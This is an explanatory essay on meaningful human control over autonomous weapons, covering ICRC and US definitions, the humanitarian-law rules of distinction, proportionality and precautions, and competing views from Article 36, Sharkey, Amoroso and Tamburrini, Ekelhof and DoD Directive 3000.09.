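# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Built from Many Technical Layers

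## What an autonomous weapon is and what lies between an order and a strike

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, and not only machines, genuinely decide when weapons use force. The phrase comes up in the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but still disagree about what human control requires. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how the weapons work, what the law requires of the people who use them, and how much technology may now lie between a commander's order and a strike.

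### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon by how its strikes are triggered. After someone switches the weapon on, its sensors measure something around it, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal. Software compares the reading with a target profile, a set of measurable features that stands for a type of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a certain military vehicle. A match sets off the strike. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), users therefore do not choose the particular person or object that the weapon hits, and probably will not know beforehand what it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the vehicle or the victim, rather than the user, as triggering the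 strike.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Mines fit it, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, and the guns that ships use against incoming missiles. A weapon does not fit if it only steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked.

That last point separates autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones. The pilot of an armed drone may be a continent away but still watches a video feed, chooses a particular truck and decides when to fire. The drone can fly its own route and keep its aim on the truck without becoming an autonomous weapon. Militaries are interested in having remotely piloted drones select targets too, so the only difference between the two kinds of weapon may be software, which isn't visible from outside.

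A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes where such software is used. Leaders decide to start an operation. Staffs then work out what to hit, in some militaries with the software's help, and pass the targets to operators, who use weapons that may or may not be autonomous. On this account the software is not a weapon, because people decide whether to act on its output. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI also lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, but warns that people may rely too heavily on what these systems produce. The distinction is sound as a definition but weaker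 as a guide to control, because an officer who glances at a machine's list and approves it has made a formal decision but may have exercised little control.

Some definitions are much narrower. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the ICRC's definition, and the US Department of Defense's very similar one, the "standard" view. The description that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 largely follows it. Lundgren and Wood complain that the standard view covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a literal reading, a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. "Demanding" definitions add conditions. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons and planned none. The philosophers Mariarosaria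 Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require a machine that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that this decides the debate in advance, since no army could test a self-modifying weapon well enough to field it lawfully. The objection is weaker than they suggest, because Taddeo and Blanchard do not require the machine to rewrite its own rules, and ordinary computers change their internal states all the time.

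The wide definition is more useful for discussing control, and Lundgren and Wood allow that its breadth may help there. Landmines and sophisticated drones share a basic difficulty in that someone has to answer for a strike on a target they never saw. The American version also expressly includes weapons that their operators can override, so a weapon with a stop button can still count as autonomous.

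### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", a cycle of decision and action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives much-cited definitions of three labels based on this loop. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input or interaction.

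The US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to stop using the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop". His main complaint is that which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates a car to keep its distance from the one ahead. A driver doing the same things is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. The same problem arises with a fighter pilot who sends an uncrewed "wingman" aircraft on a task. One might place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

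DiNapoli also points out that the labels don't specify how good the human oversight must be. A person in the loop may have an hour and a full set of photographs, or a few seconds and a coloured square on a map. In 2012, Human Rights Watch had already counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited. It cited another Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but thought human oversight would be worthless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Talk of the loop also draws attention to one person near the end of the process and away from those who designed the weapon or wrote its target profile.

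Still, the labels are useful for distinguishing what happens if the person does nothing. The strike does not happen if the person is in the loop, but goes ahead if the person is on the loop. The labels don't indicate what the person knows, how long they have to act, or whether anyone would welcome a refusal.

### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people. The ICRC told the United Nations that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the humans who use them must comply with the law. Three of the law's rules are central to nearly every argument about autonomous weapons.

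The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. The status of a person or object can change quickly. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck can be a lawful target during that trip, and it becomes a civilian object again when the military use ends.

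Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker may be allowed to destroy a radar on an empty ridge but have to spare an identical one on the roof of a crowded apartment block. A weapon that homes in on radar signals receives much the same signal from both.

The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed. If a crew is about to hit a bridge and a school bus drives onto it, the crew must reconsider and hold fire if the harm would now be excessive.

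These judgements concern particular people and things at a particular time, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make them early. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human assessment can take place between activation and strike. Users must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On the alternative view, it begins only when something matches the profile, and perhaps nobody is watching at that moment.

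The weight of this burden depends on the target. An enemy submarine is a military objective by its nature, and a weapon that detects its sonar signature is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for it. A weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over might well hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians. Militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons in the easier cases. According to the ICRC, they generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC also reports growing interest in using them against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of situations.

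### Following an order down the chain

A layer is any sensor, model, program, data link, device or organisational step that turns one input into another on the way to a strike. The chain described below is a composite. Armies use different chains, some steps run in parallel, and a simple artillery strike skips half of them.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off supplies to enemy troops across a river. The commander and staff use orders from above and reports from the front to write the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the purpose and the wanted result. Higher headquarters, with the involvement of lawyers and political leaders, issues the *rules of engagement*, which translate law and policy into permissions and limits. For example, the troops may attack supply trucks but need a general's consent to attack anything near the hospital. Up to this point, people in the chain of command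 have written everything in words.

*Sensor data* come next. Cameras, radars and satellites turn light or radio waves into images and tracks. Arms manufacturers build much of this equipment, and private companies run some of the satellites. A software contractor has typically trained the *recognition model* on labelled examples. The model takes in the images and returns a box around a shape, a label such as "military truck", and a score for how well the shape fits the label. The people who labelled the training images have in effect decided what counts as a military truck, possibly years earlier and without knowing about this river.

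*Data fusion* merges many such reports, so that a shape on video, a radar track and an intercepted call become a single object on a map. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one commercial product that does this, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts, and Palantir says it can alert users when the data satisfy a rule they have set. Targeting software then ranks the fused objects by criteria such as importance and urgency and produces a *target list*. A vendor writes the ranking code, and staff officers may choose the criteria and edit the list.

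A *language-model summary* may follow. A general-purpose model, built by an AI company and perhaps adapted for the military by another firm, condenses pages of reports on each target into a readable paragraph. Wood and colleagues write, with some reserve, that vendors advertise these models as producing clear and concise briefings. Such a model belongs in the headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in October 2026 that it was not yet clear what one would add aboard a weapon, where the software has to be narrow and the military has to be able to test it.

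The next layer is *human approval*. An officer reviews the summary, the map, an image and possibly a lawyer's advice, then approves, refuses or asks for more information. The armed forces supply this layer themselves by selecting and training officers. The officer may know some things independently, but everything on the screen has passed through the earlier layers and carries any errors they added.

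An approved target goes to the *mission planner*, a program often written by the weapon's manufacturer. It combines the target with data on terrain, weather and enemy air defences, and produces a file with a route and an aim point. For an autonomous weapon, the file would instead contain an area to search, a target profile and a time limit. The *data link*, radio equipment from another supplier, delivers the file to the weapon. While the link works, it can also carry video to the operator and an abort order to the weapon. If the enemy jams the link, it may deliver nothing.

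*Onboard guidance* takes the file and the weapon's own sensor readings as input, and outputs steering commands and finally the signal to strike. The manufacturer supplies the code, often built around parts from subcontractors. If the officer approved one particular truck and the guidance only tracks it, the weapon is not autonomous in the ICRC's sense. It is autonomous if the guidance searches an area for anything that fits the profile, because the officer has then approved only a kind of truck, and the first match triggers the strike.

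At *impact*, a fuze detonates the warhead on contact with the target or close to it. The size of the explosion depends on the warhead, which the manufacturer built and the planners chose. *Damage assessment* is the judgement of what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt. Military analysts usually make it from new images and reports, some of them from the same sensors and models as before, with software from the same sort of vendors. The assessment is used to update the target list and influences the next round of strikes.

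The order of the layers can change. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers networks in which one node spots a candidate target, another validates it and a third attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. In such a network, it may be impossible to say beforehand which combination of parts makes up the weapon system.

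### Where the views part

Suppose the officer by the river approved a search at nine o'clock, and a truck that fitted the profile drove into the area at eleven. Whether a human controlled that strike depends partly on when a human has to exercise control. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military-education site Grounded Curiosity, takes the strict view that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it operates. DiNapoli would let the military establish control by various means and at different stages of development and use, so careful testing and a tight search area could count towards it.

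People also disagree about whose control matters. The officer gave approval, but the commander set the purpose, and a contractor's staff decided what a military truck looks like. Looking only at the officer ignores people who shaped the outcome more, while looking at everyone makes it easy for each person to blame someone else. It is also unclear whether the control should be over the hit on this truck, the weapon while it is active, or the whole operation to close the river. Someone can firmly control the operation without having any say in which truck is hit.

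The remaining dispute is about evidence. A log can prove that the officer pressed a button at nine, but it will rarely show whether the officer understood the target profile, had time to doubt it, or had ever rejected a target. A foreign government is also unlikely to see the log.

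## The view that a person must judge each attack

A strict answer to these disputes is that a person must judge each attack close to the time it happens, knowing what the target is and what is around it. If that is right, the officer by the river did not control the strike at eleven, because at nine nobody could have known about that truck or who would be in it.

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a name for this view. It comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. Ministers had assured Parliament that people would always control the country's weapons. Yet Ministry of Defence doctrine treated letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as lawful if the system applied the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a person sets some of the mission's parameters even for a fully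 autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" excludes nothing until someone defines the term. The group asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

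Many people dropped the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) kept the narrow sense, calling for control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations".

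Article 36 bases its legal argument on proportionality. No formula determines when expected civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers disagree about which harms and military advantages to count. Commanders therefore make a moral judgement each time, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. Better sensors would not remove the difficulty, because they cannot determine how much civilian harm destroying a radar would justify. Article 36 adds that choosing to obey a rule has value only if one could have broken it, and that nobody wants a weapon that is free to break the law. This argument is less convincing, because civilians are just as safe when a machine avoids harming them without having chosen to.

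### What control consists of

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) base the demand for human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not substantively control the weapon. Article 36 (2015), the organization Moyes managed, had already argued the second premise to the British government.

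Roff and Moyes then list elements that increase human control over any technology, three of which concern the machine. It should be *predictable*, which depends on the setting as well as the design, because a weapon that behaves as expected at sea may not do so in a city. It should be *reliable*, and if it does fail, it should fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. It should be *transparent*, so that an operator can find out its current goals and constraints through an interface designed for practical users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory.

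The other elements concern people. Users need *accurate information* about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate. There must be *timely human action*, meaning that someone starts the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. People must also be able to intervene afterwards. There must be *accountability*, so that identifiable people know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

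By this standard, the approval at nine was valid only while the officer's picture of the area stayed accurate. The list is less strict than it looks, however. Roff and Moyes allow the later intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", so a weapon that shuts itself down might qualify. They also set no minimum for any element and leave that to political negotiation. One can use the list to compare two weapons, but not to determine whether either meets the standard.

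Roff and Moyes are much firmer about where control belongs. Military planners distinguish strategic, operational and tactical levels of war, and Roff and Moyes put control over attacks at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to apply the law. They hold that a general's order for the whole campaign cannot replace that control. They cite the treaty rule on precautions, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They also argue that the wider the attack, the less its planner knows about any one place in it.

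### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning suits riding a bicycle but is dangerous in targeting, because it leads people to suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. An operator watching men load muck rakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. An operator may also assume that a man firing a gun is hostile and fail to notice the wolf among his goats.

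Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks five arrangements by how much room they leave for deliberation:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls this the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the human really deliberates, but a ranked list tempts people to take the top entry.
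3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it. Sharkey rejects this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto. He rejects this too.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement. This is also unacceptable to him.

His objection to the veto is partly legal. The law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but under a veto system the strike goes ahead if the operator doubts or delays. He also cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. His rejection of approval rests largely on an experiment with an interface for Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. That finding is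 stronger evidence against hurried or passive approval than against approval in general. An officer with an hour, independent images and a habit of refusing might do better at level 3 than a tired officer choosing from a list at level 2.

Sharkey also sets conditions for the person in charge, including "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", active mental participation, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort the attack. Full awareness is a very demanding condition. An artillery commander who relies on a distant observer hardly meets it, yet few people think such a commander has lost control of the guns.

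### Three jobs for the human

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini set the level of human control according to what the human is there to do. They give the human three roles.

As a *fail-safe actor*, the human stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. Researchers have caused image-recognition systems to misclassify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, errors that a person would easily catch. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day comply with the law better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger, though he acknowledged daunting problems in getting them to tell targets apart. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a machine could outperform people on average and still make disastrous mistakes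 that a person would have avoided. Their reply is sound, but it assumes that the person will notice the mistake in time, and that assumption needs to be tested by experiment.

The human serves as an *accountability attractor*, someone a court can hold responsible. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so if a weapon does something bizarre, its commander can say that nobody could have foreseen it, while programmers, manufacturers and reviewers can each say they played only a limited part. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry is manageable, because a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where conditions made its strikes permissible, and a commander who used it elsewhere would be to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that commanders often cannot know enough about a crowded, fast-changing battlefield to judge whether strikes there would be permissible. Making the state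 pay for all damage would not help either, since compensation is no substitute for punishment. Burri's answer still works for a simple weapon in an empty place, where Amoroso and Tamburrini are also prepared to relax their requirements.

As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes decisions about people's lives. This role is based on the argument from dignity.

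No single level of supervision suits every weapon, so Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "bridge rules" of an if-then form. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control, on a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states would have to agree internationally on every exception:

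- Level 3, approval, may do for targets that people have already picked in planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It may also do for attacks on people or crewed vehicles where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas or in a desert.
- Level 4, the veto, may do for purely defensive weapons that fire at objects.
- Level 5 is out, unless the area and time are so narrow that the targeting decision still clearly traces back to a human.

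Weapons that loiter, learn or work in swarms are harder to predict, which pushes them towards levels 1 and 2. The Israeli Harpy NG, for instance, can circle for up to nine hours looking for radar emitters to attack. In that time the enemy may move a radar from an empty field to a site near a school.

### The argument from dignity

Some people think it would be wrong to let a machine kill soldiers by itself even if it made no mistakes and a court could always find someone to punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, builds on work by Thomas Nagel to argue that even enemies in war must acknowledge each other as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that relationship. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody has decided whether this particular person should live or die. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier, shorter article *Filling the Empty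 Box*, the complaint is that the victim loses any chance to appeal to the shared humanity of someone on the other side.

Burri disagrees, arguing that a robot that follows its program shows no more disrespect than a lion that hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this reduces a decision about life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A simpler flaw in the comparison is that people send the weapon, whereas nobody sends the lion, so one can ask whether those people show disrespect by sending it.

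A more serious difficulty is that much ordinary killing in war is just as impersonal. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it and cannot hear anyone's appeal. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner could still cease fire on seeing a white flag, or that existing practice is bad enough. Either way, dignity is a reason for a rule about weapons that kill people, but not for having a human judge each incoming missile.

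### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC draws a similar line between people and objects, mostly on legal grounds. It wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The case against letting autonomous weapons target people is that a person's legal status depends heavily on context. A civilian who steals rifles from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them for the enemy may lose protection during the theft. There is no agreed way to surrender, and even a white flag means surrender to some states and a wish to talk to others. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a weapon to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. A wounded man may lie still, or wave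 his arms in pain. The ICRC thinks an army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise such people might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Judging objects is easier than judging people, but only for some objects. A requisitioned truck or a hotel that houses troops may be a military objective only briefly, whereas a tank's status is much more stable. The ICRC would also limit how long and how widely a weapon operates and how many strikes it makes, keep it away from civilians, and require supervision and a means of switching it off wherever feasible. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to add the two limits on targets to the draft Geneva text, which contained neither. It also warned that weapons built to target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human Rights Watch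 also wants a ban on systems that target people, citing algorithmic bias as well as dignity.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each target even away from civilians, because a soldier can still try to surrender. The obvious challenge to this requirement is the border between North and South Korea, where soldiers might meet with no civilians around. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun reportedly has a fully autonomous mode.

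The two proposals differ more sharply over crewed vehicles. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a warship with hundreds of sailors aboard, because a warship's status is clear. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to at least approve the attack. The ICRC's rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid unlawful strikes, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from dignity, since these sailors, too, would die without anyone having considered them. The proposals also differ over unforeseen weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the strict levels unless states had expressly exempted the weapon, while the ICRC's rules would allow any weapon that fell outside the bans and met the restrictions.

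### Weapons that already act alone

One objection is that armed forces already use mines, ships' anti-missile guns such as the American Phalanx, and some homing missiles without judging each target. Either judging each target is unnecessary, or the view rules out some weapons that hardly anyone opposes.

Article 36 acknowledged the problem in 2013, noting that the usual defence of such weapons relies on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it operates. It objected that British doctrine did not say how tight those limits had to be, so control could gradually weaken in practice.

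Amoroso and Tamburrini assess weapons case by case. They accept a human veto for Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome when these shield people from shells and missiles. Most homing missiles pose no problem, because a person picks the target and the missile only follows it. Even a salvo of missiles that divide a specific line of tanks among themselves counts as level 1, since a person chose those tanks. They would not exempt the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" and selects its own targets. The Royal Air Force found an autonomous-only version incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 asked for a modification that let a person select the target by laser.

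Mines are a poor precedent for the claim that weapons without supervision are acceptable. According to the ICRC, states agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned mines triggered by people. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, however, even though nobody judges the vehicle that sets one off.

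These replies defend the view only by changing it. A crew with seconds to veto an interception does not deliberate about each missile, so Sharkey's levels, which allow no exceptions, would rule out the arrangement. The ship's gun is tolerable because almost anything that flies at a warship in that way is a weapon and civilians are rarely nearby, though the Patriot shootings show that the exceptions matter. The defensible version of the view requires a person to judge each target wherever the facts could differ from one target to the next.

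### What counts as one attack

The other objection is that the word "attack" can cover too much. In law, one attack can involve many uses of force against many objects, as Article 36 accepted from the start. If a commander may call a week of strikes across a province one attack, a single judgement at the start meets the requirement but gives the commander very little control over the strikes.

Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not settle how close together the targets of an attack must be or how long an attack can last. They argue that this makes a separate requirement of human control necessary. Autonomous weapons make it easier to strike scattered objects of the same type, so they expect armies to be tempted to stretch the term "attack" beyond the tactical level. In their view, a weapon must not move from one attack to another without a human order. They explain why there must be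 a limit on what counts as one attack, but they do not specify that limit.

The ICRC counts attacks more strictly, treating each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack. If the weapon does this twenty times, the user must have judged all twenty attacks at activation. A commander may weigh the military advantage of several strikes together if they serve a single aim, such as destroying an air-defence system, provided that the whole is a finite event. The ICRC's method prevents a commander from hiding bad strikes in a large operation. However, it does not provide for anyone to reassess each target after activation, so the ICRC relies heavily on its limits on targets, time and place.

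Article 36's own test is more useful. It wrote in 2013 that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that need "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". Under this test, the number of targets matters less than how much they differ. One judgement can cover a column of tanks on an empty road, because what is true of the first tank is very probably true of the last. Ten trucks in different villages over an afternoon need separate judgements, because each has its own passengers and bystanders. Commanders would still have to estimate how quickly the facts might change, and careful officers could disagree about whether a judgement still holds after an hour.

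## The view that control runs through the whole chain of command

Air forces regularly drop bombs based on judgements that other people made hours or days earlier. Some scholars and officials take this practice as their model. They hold that people control weapons through planning, design, testing, training and command, so nobody has to judge each engagement as it happens. In their view, asking only what the last person before the strike knew would miss most of the human decisions behind it.

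### One bomb, phase by phase

Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* uses a routine mission to show where those decisions are made. A pilot flies an F-16 to attack a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. The account comes from a research project that included interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

The mission involves *deliberate* targeting, in which staff have known about the target long enough to prepare. Intelligence officers, legal advisers and a commander at a higher headquarters have vetted and approved the compound, typically before anyone considered which weapon to use. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point, a recommended mix of weapons and an estimate that civilian harm will be low if the crew takes certain precautions. The forecast is for a cloudy night with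 heavy rain.

The flight then follows a cycle of six phases:

| Phase | What the pilot does | What other people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the zone from which the bomb can reach the target | Planners have set the coordinates |
| Fix | Relies on the aircraft's systems, because cloud hides the compound | Headquarters has identified the compound as a military objective |
| Track | Almost nothing, because a compound does not move | |
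| Target | Makes sure the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact are in the aircraft's computer | Staff have checked the law and estimated civilian harm, and commanders have settled who may authorise the release |
| Engage | Presses the release switch at about the moment the computer suggests | Planners have chosen the bomb and the aim point |
| Assess | Reports the hit | Others gather further evidence of the damage |

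The pilot sees so little because a JDAM needs only coordinates and so works through cloud, whereas a laser-guided bomb needs someone to point the beam at the target. When the risk to civilians and friendly troops is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission before releasing a JDAM. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point, but trusts superiors to have chosen a lawful target, the computer to time the release, and the bomb to go where it should.

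Pilots may know even less in *dynamic* targeting, where the target appears too late for full planning. They may take off with only the coordinates of an area to patrol, and later attack a target without knowing its type.

Pressing a button when prompted by a computer does not count as control by Article 36's standard. Ekelhof notes that one could also argue that the pilot does have control, since the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. But she thinks it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. She calls this *distributed control*.

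Ekelhof's example is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon does not need to see the target. It is weaker evidence that nobody has to judge each target, because staff at headquarters had already judged this compound before the weapon was released. They knew which buildings the bomb would hit and had considered who might be nearby. If a weapon searches an area for trucks, nobody in the chain of command has considered the particular truck it finds.

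### From control to command

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre summarized this broader idea of control as three components in a 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's makers have designed and tested it, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

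Noel Sharkey could accept much of the first two components. The third component gives engineers, testers and instructors a share in control, although they may finish their work years before a strike. The components do not specify whether "the target" means one truck or a type of truck, so they do not determine whether the officer by the river had enough information.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the word "control" with "command". They rely on Australian military doctrine, in which command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would have people command more capable machines in the spirit of *mission command*,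 an approach with roots in the Prussian army. A leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order well enough to depart from its wording. A lieutenant ordered to stop supply trucks will let one through if it turns out to be full of children, but an autonomous weapon has only its target profile to go by. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, marking several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines because the answer depends on the context. A commander can also trust the lieutenant partly because a court can punish the lieutenant for an unlawful killing, a reason that doesn't apply to a machine.

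### The American standard

United States policy follows the broad view. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre and Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 primer, both worked on the policy. Scharre led the group that drafted the original 2012 version, according to the think tank that published his commentary on the 2023 update, and Horowitz worked on that update as a Pentagon official.

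"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", since the right level of judgement can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement is about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can exercise it by assessing the area and deciding to launch, after which the weapon may operate alone. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop.

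Officials often misstate what the policy requires. In 2021 an American colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Defense Department official made much the same mistake in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the directive maintained that an operator "has always been in the loop".

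The directive mostly requires work before a strike. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, look for unexpected behaviour, and retest it after relevant changes. The military must also train the people who will use it.

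Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

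This senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which are supposed to engage only targets that an operator has selected, or supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and deployed drones by firing at objects. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, which is too general. The search by the river would therefore need the senior review, because the officer selected only a type of truck. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

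The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon, including those that target people, although weapons that target people do not qualify for the exemptions. It sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but does not define an acceptable level. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported that the 2023 version made the review process clearer without adding major new limits on development.

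It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out much of the headquarters software that ranks targets. That gap is odd if control runs through the whole chain of command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes closing it by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. When Human Rights Watch (2023) looked into them, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still not saying whether it had reviewed any. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments, and notice of any waiver, but the reports go to its defence committees.

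### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It keeps commanders responsible and accountable, and bars companies from being able to disable or substantially alter a system without government approval. It calls for "controllability" rather than human judgement over the use of force, which it never mentions. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An army could meet that definition by noticing a wrong strike and preventing the next one.

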